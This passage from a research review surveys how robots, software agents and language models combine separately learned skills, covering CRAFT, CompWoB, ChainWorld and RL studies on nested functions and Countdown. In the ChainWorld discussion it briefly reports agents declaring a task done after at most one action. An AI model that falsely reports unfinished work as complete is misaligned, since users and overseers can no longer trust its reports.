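Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to a *vision shortcut*. In the demonstrations, the camera view often reveals the task, so a network can learn to predict the right movement while making little use of the instruction. In a new pairing, the view still suggests the old task. Given no instruction, π0.5 turned on the stove in one trial and put a bowl on a plate in another.

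The errors mostly fit this explanation. When a model completed the wrong task, it was almost always a trained task with the same object or destination as the instruction. But three of the four models completed no task in about a third of their attempts, sometimes because they failed to grasp the object, so the shortcut is not the only problem.

Yang and colleagues studied this effect in a controlled setting, using cubes and plates in four colours. The demonstrations covered only matching colours, such as the yellow cube on the yellow plate, which left 12 mixed pairings for the test. Their remedy, CRAFT, also trains the network on altered instructions. For example, it may pair an image of the robot holding the yellow cube with an instruction that names the green plate. No demonstration shows the right movement for this case. In another demonstration, the robot places a green cube on the green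 plate, but the plate is somewhere else, so copying the movement would send the arm to the wrong spot.

CRAFT works around this by having the network form two internal summaries, a skill summary from the image and instruction together and a state summary from the image alone. In training, CRAFT combines the skill summary from the altered example with the state summary from the green-cube demonstration, and adjusts the network until the two together produce the movement in that demonstration. This works only if the network forms the same skill summary for "holding a yellow cube, told to use the green plate" as for any other placing on the green plate. CRAFT also alters the instructions for later steps and trains the network to continue its current movement when only those have changed.

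| Test | New pairings | Standard training | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube and place it (simulated) | 12 of 16 | 1–8% | 64–84% |
| The same, then press a button (simulated) | 6 of 8 | 0.3–1.1% | 32–63% |
| Pick up a cube and place it (real robot) | 12 of 16 | 9 of 60 attempts | 43 of 60 attempts |

The ranges cover three models, all of which still succeeded on at least 94 percent of attempts at the demonstrated pairings after CRAFT. Standard training looks somewhat better when it changes less of the network, since one lighter version reached 46 percent on the first test with one model. Both kinds of altered instruction were necessary. Two models reached 12 and 15 percent on the first test with only the instructions that changed the current step, and stayed below 6 percent with only those that changed a later step.

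Yang and colleagues also cut the demonstrations into single skills, trained the models on the pieces, and then ran the right skills in order. This comes close to training skills separately and testing them together. The models succeeded on new pairings 13 to 26 percent of the time with two skills and 0.3 to 6 percent with three. They may still have learned the shortcut from the single-skill pieces, because whenever the robot placed something on the green plate, it was holding a green cube.

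CRAFT's gains are large, but the test is narrower than those the animals faced. The steps always came in the same order, so the robot had to combine familiar objects and places in new ways but never had to reorder familiar actions. The altered instructions also gave the network practice with the test pairings, because the 12 mixed pairings of four cubes and four plates were the only ones missing from the demonstrations. The network never saw the movements for these pairings, but a stricter test would also keep some of them out of the altered instructions.

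### One agent that builds skills and another that combines them

CRAFT puts all the skills into one network, whereas Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*, keep a library of separate policies and use language models to build it and draw on it.

The building agent cuts complete demonstrations into overlapping skills, so the training data for each skill include the end of the one before. For each skill it trains four policies, each with a different assumption about what the movement depends on. For example, a policy that stores movements relative to the object should still work when the object is somewhere new. The agent then writes a note on each policy, listing its assumption, where it can start and should end, the range of starting situations in its data, and how it performed in trial runs.

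While the robot works, a second agent reads the goal, the current situation and these notes. It cannot modify the policies, but it picks one and decides how long to run it and when to stop, for instance once the gripper has closed to under 3 centimetres and the object has risen more than 4 centimetres.

The researchers tested the system on five long simulated tasks, with 12 demonstrations of each. Sixteen test cases skipped steps, reordered them, or started with the task partly done in a way that did not appear in the demonstrations. In the demonstrations of one task, the robot took a red block out of a drawer before putting a blue one in. In one test case, it had to put in the blue block while leaving the red one in the drawer, so the placing skill had to start from a situation that was not in the demonstrations.

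| Version | New sequences completed, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 8 |
| Three policies per skill and no trial runs | 7 |
| One vision-language-action model, given skill names by the same agent | 6 |
| Notes reduced to trial scores and ending conditions | 3 |
| No notes | 2 |
| A fixed rule following the demonstrated order, instead of the second agent | 1 |

Sixteen cases are too few to show a real difference between 8 and 7 or 6. The drop from 8 to 2 is better evidence that the notes matter, because the policies were the same in both versions.

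In one of the successes, the robot had to return a full container without pouring out its contents. The note on the returning policy described an empty container, but it also showed that the policy did not depend on the contents. The agent correctly concluded that the policy would work on a full container too. That choice involved more than responding to a familiar cue, although the agent's ability to make it came from the language model's general training rather than from the 12 demonstrations.

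Common failures involved the robot dropping an object, pushing a drawer shut, or using a skill in a situation it had not been trained for. The demonstrations contained no recoveries, so the library had no skill for finding a dropped object. The notes could also mislead the agent. When the objects in a task of uncovering and inserting a peg were moved to new places, the system succeeded in 8 of 8 attempts without trial runs and in 1 of 8 with them. The trial runs had all started from demonstrated situations, and their results led the agent to avoid a policy that would have worked.

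### Web tasks joined with "and then"

Web tasks are easier to combine than a robot's kitchen tasks, because a ticked box stays ticked and the agent has no objects to drop. Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) took advantage of this in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* to build CompWoB, a set of 50 combined tasks. Each consists of two to eight simple tasks, such as ticking certain checkboxes, entering a password and closing a dialog box, and its instructions join them with "and then".

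Furuta and colleagues compared prompted agents with fine-tuned agents. The prompted agents were general language models of the time, given instructions and a few worked examples. The fine-tuned agents were smaller models trained on many demonstrations of single tasks but none of combined tasks.

| Agents | Single tasks | Combined tasks | Combined, with instructions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
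| Prompted, average | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned, average | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| Best fine-tuned agent (HTML-T5++) | 95.2% | 61.5% | not given separately |

If combining tasks added no difficulty, an agent that completes 94 percent of single tasks would complete about 88 percent of two-task combinations and 61 percent of eight-task ones. The prompted agents fell far short of these rates, even though 40 of the 50 combinations had only two or three tasks. Some of the shortfall may reflect missing skills, because the researchers gave these agents worked examples for at most the first two tasks in a combination. The fine-tuned agents had practised the single tasks in training, so their results are better evidence that combining tasks is difficult. By the same calculation, the best of them should have completed about 91 percent of two-task combinations, but it completed 61.5 percent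 of all the combinations.

In the reversed version, instructions took the form "do B after doing A". The agents' examples had always listed steps in the order to perform them, and many agents apparently relied on that order. They also often skipped necessary steps. Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 raised the best prompted agent's score on combined tasks from 28.7 to 56.0 percent, so a better general model closed much of the gap without training on combinations.

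### Work that crosses applications

Agents have since become much better at short tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on a verified version of OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks. The strongest agent tested, GPT 5.5, finished 31 percent of the chains when given one task at a time and 15 percent when given all the tasks at once.

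In their tests, GPT 5.5 completed 63 percent of the individual tasks in the chains when it received them one at a time and 49 percent when it received them together. If tasks within a chain succeeded independently at those rates, it would have finished about 27 and 14 percent of the chains, which is close to its actual results. Agents therefore seem to fail chains because they do each task less well when it shares a session with others. This conclusion is tentative because Siu and colleagues did not test the same agents on the same tasks alone.

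Of the sampled failures, 60 percent were near misses, such as a file with one wrong value. When tasks came one at a time, 15 percent of the failures involved an agent that declared a later task done after at most one action. The two robot policies that stopped after placing the bookmark behaved similarly.

Phone tasks show a similar gap. In *iOSWorld* (2026), the best scores with both screenshots and a text description of the screen were 93 percent on single-app tasks and 37 percent on tasks that needed several apps. Each run was limited to 50 steps. With screenshots alone, the Anthropic and OpenAI models averaged 42 to 45 steps per task, so models may have run out of steps on some of the longer tasks.

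Agents that have trouble carrying information between applications can be trained to do it. In *CompoWorld*, Xiao-Wen Yang, Weiyi Xu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, with more than 10,000 tools between them. Each training task combines five services, and the agent has to get information from one service before it can act in the next. It also has to return to at least one service because the information it read there has gone out of date. There are about 147 billion ways to choose five services from 448, so an agent will rarely see the same set twice.

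The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, by SFT on 3,000 successful runs and then by RL on 1,000 tasks. The RL reward gave more weight to the requirements that most attempts missed. Suppose a task has two requirements, and of eight attempts seven meet the first and one meets the second. An attempt that meets only the first gets a reward of 0.13, and one that meets only the second gets 0.87, whereas equal weights would give each 0.5. RL added only 1.2 points on average across eight benchmarks, so most of the improvement came from SFT.

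On AutomationBench, a set of office workflows that span several applications, the model's share of fully completed tasks rose from 10.3 to 32.3 percent. With partial credit, its average score rose from 42 to 73 percent, so it often met most of a workflow's requirements without finishing it.

In a comparison that bears more directly on separate training, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 1,000 runs that each used a single service and another on 1,000 runs that combined services. On AutomationBench, the single-service copy scored 12.8 percent and the combined copy 33.3 percent. On a banking benchmark, the single-service copy scored 9.6 percent, below the untrained model's 10.7 percent, and the combined copy scored 17.5 percent. One would expect this from the formal bound on coverage, because single-service runs never include the situations that arise between services. However,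 the combined runs were probably also longer and harder, so the combined copy got more practice from the same number of examples.

AutomationBench does not reuse the services from training in a controlled way, so these scores measure how well the training transfers to other work, not success on held-out combinations. The table in *CompoWorld* compares the model with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have outscored. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 26.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, and Fame Systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users* gives 31.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, perhaps on a different version of the benchmark.

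### Where the leading agents stand

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks for computers, phones and web browsers, some of which cross from a desktop to a phone. People needed an average of 68 steps per task, compared with 15 on the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 68.5 percent of the tasks, and people succeeded on 77.3 percent. The three leading models all did better than people on Linux, but the best model results were about 34 points below the human ones on iPhones and about 26 points below on Macs.

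GPT-6 Astra completed 126 of the 157 tasks in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), which cover robotics and simulated homes and laboratories. Excluding the tasks from ScienceWorld and VirtualHome, two existing simulators, it completed 42 of 63. All ten models in the comparison failed the same 15 tasks.

Software that an agent has to keep extending is harder. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents handle a series of requests, building on the code they wrote for earlier ones, and a run counts as solved only if every step earns full credit. On 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any of its four attempts. Every model's performance fell most between the first and second fifths of a task. A constant chance of error at every step would also cause the most failures early, when more runs are still on track, so the early steps are not necessarily harder.

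*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, describes a recurring pattern in which agents that can do the parts of a task do not reliably complete the whole. Compounding errors explain some of these failures, but the review also reports that success falls faster on long tasks than a constant error rate would predict. It suggests that agents have trouble noticing and undoing early mistakes.

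None of these scores isolates the ability to combine separately trained skills. Epstein knew that his pigeons had never earned food by pushing a box with the banana in view. People outside the companies that make the leading models do not know which sequences those models have practised, and training on long tasks is common. A model that completes a 68-step task may therefore be drawing on many similar sequences. A failure may come from difficulty with a single control, such as a date picker on a phone. The benchmarks also have no control group that lacks one of the skills, and few of them test each skill alone in the situation where the longer task needs it.

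The clearest evidence on combining skills therefore comes from smaller models whose training sets the researchers chose, such as the vision-language-action models with the coloured cubes and the fine-tuned web agents. The companies could run the same kind of test on their strongest models by choosing some pairs of skills in advance and excluding from training every sequence that joins them.

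## Language models taught single functions and tested on nested ones

Researchers can control which sequences an open language model has practised by inventing skills that are absent from its training text and teaching them one at a time. Most such studies use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) because they are cheap to retrain. The leading systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so these experiments show how a model learns to combine skills but do not measure how well the best models do it.

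### Invented string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 25 functions that each turn one string of letters into another. The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so the model cannot infer what they do from the names.

Suppose func_16 reverses a string and func_15 repeats its last letter. To work out func_15(func_16("cat")), the model has to reverse "cat" first to get "tac", then repeat the last letter to get "tacc". Applying the functions in the other order would give "ttac".

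In the first stage, the researchers showed the model each function's definition, had it work through examples and kept the correct answers. They then trained it to produce the same working from the function's name alone. In the second stage, the model saw only names and was trained by reinforcement learning on single functions, nested pairs or a mixture, with a reward for the correct final string and no examples to copy. The researchers split the functions into two sets, using one for this training and the other for testing. The model had seen the functions in the test set only individually.

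Another version of the model was trained on pairs in the second stage with *rejection fine-tuning* instead of RL. In this method, a model makes many attempts and then learns to copy the correct ones.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

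On problems that nested four functions, reinforcement learning (RL) on pairs raised accuracy from 1 percent to about 15 percent, while the model trained with RL on single functions stayed near zero. The single-function model got about 90 percent of single functions right. If combining functions added no difficulty, it would have solved about 81 percent of nested pairs and 73 percent of nested triples.

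Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the mistakes in answers to three-function problems. In more than half of its failures, the model trained on single functions ignored the nesting, as if the problem contained only one function. In most of the rest, it misread which function applied to what. After RL on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong.

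The model's accuracy still fell faster as more functions were nested than a constant error rate would predict. A score of 64 percent on pairs implies about 80 percent per function, which would give 51 percent for three functions and 41 percent for four. Poor coverage in the training data could explain some of the shortfall, because the output of two functions may look unlike the strings on which the model learned the third.

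The researchers then tested whether the ability to combine functions carries over to *Countdown*, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing given numbers. None of the models had received RL training on Countdown.

| Taught the basic skills of Countdown | RL on string functions | Accuracy on three-number puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| No | Singles and pairs | Failed completely |
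| Yes | None | about 17% |
| Yes | Singles | about 20% |
| Yes | Singles and pairs | 35% |

With four numbers, the model in the last row solved about 6 percent of puzzles, and the others almost none. Practice at nesting functions therefore helped with a different task, but only if the model already had that task's basic skills. The model may have learned a general habit, such as writing out each intermediate result, which would help with almost any multi-step problem.

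### Whether RL adds abilities

These results bear on a dispute about what RL does to a language model. The model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so a new success after RL might come from an ability it already had but seldom used.

The main evidence on both sides is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL often raises pass@k when *k* is small, but that the gain shrinks as *k* grows and disappears when *k* is large. On this view, RL mostly makes the model more likely to give answers that it could already produce.

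Yuan and colleagues also found that, on problems with one or two functions, the RL-trained model's lead over the starting model shrank as both were given more attempts. On more deeply nested problems, the lead grew. With five functions, the model trained with RL on single functions and pairs led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. They argue that earlier studies used problems the starting model could often solve, so the model had little need to learn anything new from RL.

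A widening gap is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Suppose RL only raises *p* from 0.1 percent to 4 percent.

| Attempts | Before RL | After RL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% | 4 points |
| 32 | 3% | 73% | 70 points |
| 1,024 | 64% | 100% | 36 points |
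| 8,192 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gap widens and then closes. If RL instead raised *p* from 30 to 80 percent, the gap would start at 50 points and nearly vanish within 16 attempts. Whether researchers see the gap widen or narrow therefore depends on how rare correct answers were before RL and how many attempts they count, and neither pattern shows whether the model gained an ability.

Part of the disagreement is over words. Yuan and colleagues point out that any reasonable model would solve any problem given unlimited attempts. For someone using the model, an answer that appears once in a million attempts is little different from one that never appears. But finding out what RL can teach requires looking at how the model reaches its answers, which pass@k does not record.

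### Shortcuts made of known steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on invented rewriting rules so that they could check every step. For example, a rule might allow replacing the letter b with dff, or dff with b. The training text consisted of random chains of these rewrites, each applied to the word the previous one had produced. An earlier version of the study, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, appeared at the ICML 2026 conference.

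The network then had to reduce a long word to the single letter from which it had been expanded. The researchers limited the length of its answers so that it had no room to apply the rules one at a time on the harder problems. Before RL, they gave it 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems. It solved 10 of the 16 that fitted within the limit, 3 of the 16 that were one step too long, 1 of the 16 that were two steps too long, and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it solved problems of the hardest kinds within 16 attempts.

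The network merged rewrite rules into single steps. For example, if ae shrinks to c and bc shrinks to a, then bae can shrink straight to a. The training text contained no merged steps. Early in reinforcement learning, the network's successful answers consisted mostly of single rewrites. Merged steps started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single rewrites by about round 12,500. Most of the merged steps it used at the end had already appeared earlier in training.

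The reward did not require any of this to be valid. It depended only on the format and the final letter, so a false rewrite that happened to end on the right letter earned as much as a sound one. Rejection fine-tuning produced many false rewrites, while RL kept them rare. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by the way this kind of RL, called GRPO, scores several attempts at the same problem against one another. Leaving out some details, it makes a step more or less common in proportion to

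(share of successes that contain it) − (share of failures that contain it)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a false rewrite appears in one of the successes and four of the six failures. The false rewrite's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 4/6, or about −0.17, so RL makes it less common. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy both successes in full, including the false rewrite.

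The letters in these rules mean nothing, so the network could have memorised a list of merged rewrites that earned rewards. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to simplify logical circuits. They gave the logical operations invented names and taught the model to remove one operation at a time. Before RL, the model rarely solved problems too long for that method, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four rising levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each. All of these solutions used at least one valid merged step.

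The model also applied a merged step that the training had neither shown nor required. It replaced "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" with X, which is valid because the bracketed part is always false. It did this correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, and the model without RL never did. Memorising strings cannot explain this, although Qwen3-4B had probably been trained on ordinary text containing the same simplification under its usual name.

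These results show that RL can produce steps a model almost never took before. Here, RL taught the network to do several rewrites at once. But the network had seen rewrites in chains from the start, so the results do not show that RL can join skills a model has only practised separately.

### Arithmetic with eleven renamed numbers

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found a limit to what RL can combine. The study used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the Llama that Yuan and colleagues used. Its problems use only the numbers 0 to 10, with arithmetic that wraps around after 10, so 7 + 5 = 1. Each problem gives the numbers new names.

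In one two-part problem, e4 stands for 5, e0 for 1 and e1 for 0. In the first part, an unknown number times e4 gives e4, so the unknown is 1, or e0. In the second part, another unknown number plus the first answer gives e0, so this unknown is 0 and the final answer is e1.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on separate problems of two to five arithmetic steps. They also trained one version on two-part problems like the one above. Both versions then underwent RL on chains of three to five parts. The version trained on two-part problems improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it had learned to solve every kind of part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL can extend an existing ability to combine skills but does not create one.

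Another of their experiments supports the view that RL mainly selects. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can work forwards or backwards on either kind, but each method suits one kind much better. The researchers gave some models worked examples of one method and others a random mixture of both. The table shows accuracy on problems of six to nine steps, longer than any in the worked examples.

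| Methods in the worked examples | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model taught both methods learned within about 40 training steps which one to use for which kind of problem, then kept getting more accurate with each method. A model taught only one method never learned the other. On the kind of problem that did not suit its method, it scored 9 to 12 percent before and after RL, about what guessing among eleven answers would give.

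### Why the two results differ

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions even though its first stage of training contained only single ones. One difference is that Yuan and colleagues began RL with pairs of functions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems of at least three parts. Yuan and colleagues' starting model already solved about 5 percent of three-function problems, and presumably more of the pairs, so it often had a correct attempt to learn from. A model that had never carried an answer from one part to the next would rarely have got through three or more parts.

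Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this condition formally in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. RL makes a step more common only if the model already takes it sometimes and attempts that include it succeed more often than attempts that do not.

Guessing could make the problem worse. A model that guesses among eleven names will be right about 9 percent of the time. Suppose a model carries answers forward properly in 1 percent of its attempts, gets 60 percent of those right, and guesses in the rest. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will earn about 60 rewards for carrying answers forward and 900 for lucky guesses, so RL would mostly reinforce guessing. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the answer was a string of letters, which is very hard to guess, so nearly every reward went to an attempt that had applied the functions correctly.

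The other likely cause is the models' earlier training. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan and colleagues started from a large model trained on ordinary text, which may already have contained the patterns needed for combining functions. Nested brackets, for instance, are common in computer code. In the rewriting study, the researchers controlled this earlier exposure. When the training text seldom showed one shrinking step directly after another, the network never reliably developed merged steps under RL. A control network did no better when it saw more shrinking steps, about as many as one of the successful networks had, but fewer of them in a row.

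These two explanations may describe the same thing, since a model that has seen combinations will make more correct attempts for RL to build on. This is why engineers often "warm start" a model with worked examples before RL. A direct test would be to take the version of Qwen that had not seen two-part problems and start its RL on those instead of on three- to five-part ones. If it learned to combine functions, the earlier failure came from starting with problems that were too hard.

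Kong and colleagues used SFT to train a model on chains of three functions, drawn from 24 of the string functions, and tested it on chains of four. It solved 4.8 percent, so seeing chains in training was not enough by itself. After RL on single functions it solved 14.8 percent, and after the same amount of RL on chains of three it solved 42.6 percent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports a similar advantage for training on whole chains of data-structure operations.

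Covering every function in SFT also helped. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of SFT but included them in RL, the model solved 36 percent of new three-function chains, compared with 55 percent when SFT had covered every function. Repeating the SFT chains in RL helped less than training on different combinations, which produced the largest improvement on new chains.

### Which combinations come first

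Brackets fix the order in which nested functions run, but in Countdown a model has to find the sequence of operations itself. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) by RL on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. They sorted the solutions by shape, ignoring the particular numbers, so 6/3 + 4 has the shape A/B + C.

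The usual way of generating these puzzles produces easy shapes more often, because a sum of four numbers can be written as an expression in 120 ways, but A/(B − C/D) in only one. Park and colleagues therefore chose each shape about equally often, then filled in the numbers.

They then removed A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number shape built on it. The smallest model still learned to use the missing shapes, starting with the three-number one. Before RL, it could write expressions of these shapes but rarely did so for puzzles that needed them, even with many more attempts than it would get during RL. It therefore seems to have learned during RL when a shape is useful. The missing shapes were only mildly new, since the model could still practise dividing two numbers, and adding a number to a result, in other shapes.

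The models learned some shapes much sooner than others. For four-number solutions that end in a division, the table shows what share of a model's answers of each shape were correct.

| Shape of the solution | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers divided by two numbers, as in (A + B)/(C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers divided by one, as in (A × B + C)/D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
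| One number divided by three, as in A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The last row contains puzzles such as making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, which is solved by 8/(3 − 8/3), because 8/3 is 2⅔, 3 − 2⅔ is ⅓, and 8 divided by ⅓ is 24. A model that writes this solution from left to right has to write "8 divided by" before it has worked out the bracket. In (A × B + C)/D, by contrast, each operation uses the result of the one before, so the model can build the solution one operation at a time.

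Park and colleagues call this difficulty a *lookahead bottleneck*. It would limit planning, but it seems to shrink as models grow. The smallest model was 16 points worse on the one-by-three shape than on the three-by-one shape, and the largest was only 3 points worse. For solutions that end in a subtraction, the largest model did slightly better on the shape that needs looking ahead (86 percent against 84). Models can also write out their working before they answer, which lets them find the bracket first. The order of difficulty seems to depend on the training as well as the puzzles, since a comparison model trained with SFT learned the shapes in a different order.

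### Mathematical skills that have to merge

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could combine separately trained skills using *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics problems that a program generates from templates. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of problem, with no example that needed both skills, and then tested it on problems that did, a design close to the one Epstein used with pigeons.

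One pairing joined finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers with finding the real roots of a polynomial, the values of *x* that make it zero. The test was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, the factor they share.

After RL, the model often scored above 69 percent on the separate skills, but in almost all pairings it still failed to solve problems that needed both skills. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training, which provided no incentive to combine skills. Their own model, trained with RL on single functions, failed in the same way.

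Sun and colleagues also designed the OMEGA problems to require more than running two skills in order. The only real root of the first polynomial above is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2. A model that found these roots as it had practised and then looked for one in common would wrongly conclude that the polynomials share no factor. It has to adapt the skill by splitting each polynomial into factors, including one that has no real roots. Failures on such problems are therefore weak evidence about whether the model could have combined the two skills without changing them.

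### Skills shown only in the prompt

A language model can also learn a skill from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can combine skills learned this way. They tested 12 open models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on nine tasks that each combine two simple ones.

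In one task, a star before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". Given "rich humble" with both symbols, the right answer is "proud poor". The prompt doesn't explain the symbols but contains some examples with only the star, some with only the hash sign, and usually a few with both.

More examples of the combined task helped the models, but more examples of the single tasks made them worse at combining those tasks. When the number of examples of each single task rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama model dropped by 7.5 percent.

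The models often did only one of the two tasks. When the prompt gave more examples of finding opposites, a model more often found the opposites but left the words in their original order. Vision-language-action robots made a similar mistake when they carried out a familiar task instead of the new one. The language models mostly seemed to match the question to examples with the same symbols. When Liu and colleagues put unrelated symbols in the combined examples and the question, the number of single-task examples made little difference.

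Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help, because a model could still match a single-task example to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting every single-task example as a combined one with the other step marked as missing. An example of opposites fills in the first step and marks the second as missing, and an example of swapping does the reverse. This format shows which step each example belongs to. It works only if the person writing the prompt already knows the order of the steps, so the model does not have to work it out.

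## Training on single steps compared with training on whole chains

Yuan and colleagues taught a language model string functions, then trained it with reinforcement learning (RL). RL on single functions left the model almost unable to nest three of them, while RL on pairs generalized to longer chains. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), Yu He, Yingxi Li and colleagues looked for the same difference in other tasks and models and proposed a mathematical explanation.

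### Inserting and deleting in five data structures

Their tasks use five data structures, or standard ways for a program to store information: arrays (ordered lists), binary search trees (smaller values branch left and larger ones right), heaps (trees with the smallest value on top), hashmaps (items placed in numbered buckets) and Bloom filters (rows of counters that record which items were added).

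A single-step problem requires one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3] if positions are counted from 0. A chain requires several operations, so after that insertion the model might have to delete the item at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1, which leaves [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model gets a reward only if the final list is right.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with RL on single steps and another on chains, for the same number of training steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths up to 30. Length is the number of starting items and, in a chain, also the number of operations.

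In the simplest chains, the model repeats one skill, insertion. Training on single insertions made the model better at single insertions but only marginally better at chains of them. Training on whole chains improved both.

The gap between single-step and chain training widened when chains mixed insertions with deletions. Single-step training gave little or no improvement on these chains, and the model stayed close to its untrained level as the number of switches between the two skills rose. The chain-trained copy was about as good at single operations as the copy trained only on those. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern on mixed chains.

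The hardest problems branch and merge. The model has to build a segment tree, which splits a list into halves, splits the halves again, and stores a summary of every piece. Each summary includes the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of the piece. For the list 2, −1, 3, −5 that sum is 4, from the first three numbers. This stretch spans both halves, so the model has to add the largest sum that ends at the left half's last number (2 − 1 = 1) to the largest sum that starts at the right half's first number (3). It needs two separate earlier results, and the previous step supplies only one of them.

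All the models were nearly perfect at the separate steps of building such a tree. On whole trees, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the lists got longer. Training on whole chains worked much better, although accuracy still dropped steeply.

The comparison favours chain training in some ways. Both copies saw the same number of problems, but a chain of eight operations gives eight times as much practice as a single operation. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* avoids this by counting a chain of three steps as three examples. Chains of insertions also make the lists grow, so the chain-trained copy trained on larger structures. But extra practice probably doesn't explain the segment tree result, because the model was already nearly perfect at every step.

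He and colleagues also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on chains. To make the fine-tuning data, they wrote a template for each operation and had a program fill in the values to produce complete worked solutions. The fine-tuned model did well on problems of the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer ones, where the RL model did better. The templates may explain part of the difference. In the researchers' other trials, requiring a fixed format for intermediate results lowered accuracy, perhaps because it stopped the models from correcting themselves.

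Training on whole chains did not supply missing skills. A model trained to build binary search trees improved only slightly at building a version for two-dimensional points, which requires an additional operation.

As a more practical test, they used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model turns a request into calls to software functions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 requests that needed one call each, and another on 300 that needed several. The single-call copy did poorly on requests for several calls, while the other did well on both kinds. But *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that the calls in these requests do not depend on each other. A typical request asks for the weather in several cities. The pilot therefore tests whether a model makes all the calls, not whether it can use the result of one call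 in the next.

### Word problems joined end to end

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found the same gap with school mathematics. They joined word problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next. In one of their chains, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at \$12 an hour and earns \$10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, has half the money and gets \$45 from her family, so she still needs \$5. James writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, or 1,040 pages a year.

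Several versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct received the same amount of RL, each on a different mixture of problems. The table shows how often each version solved chains of each length.

| RL training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
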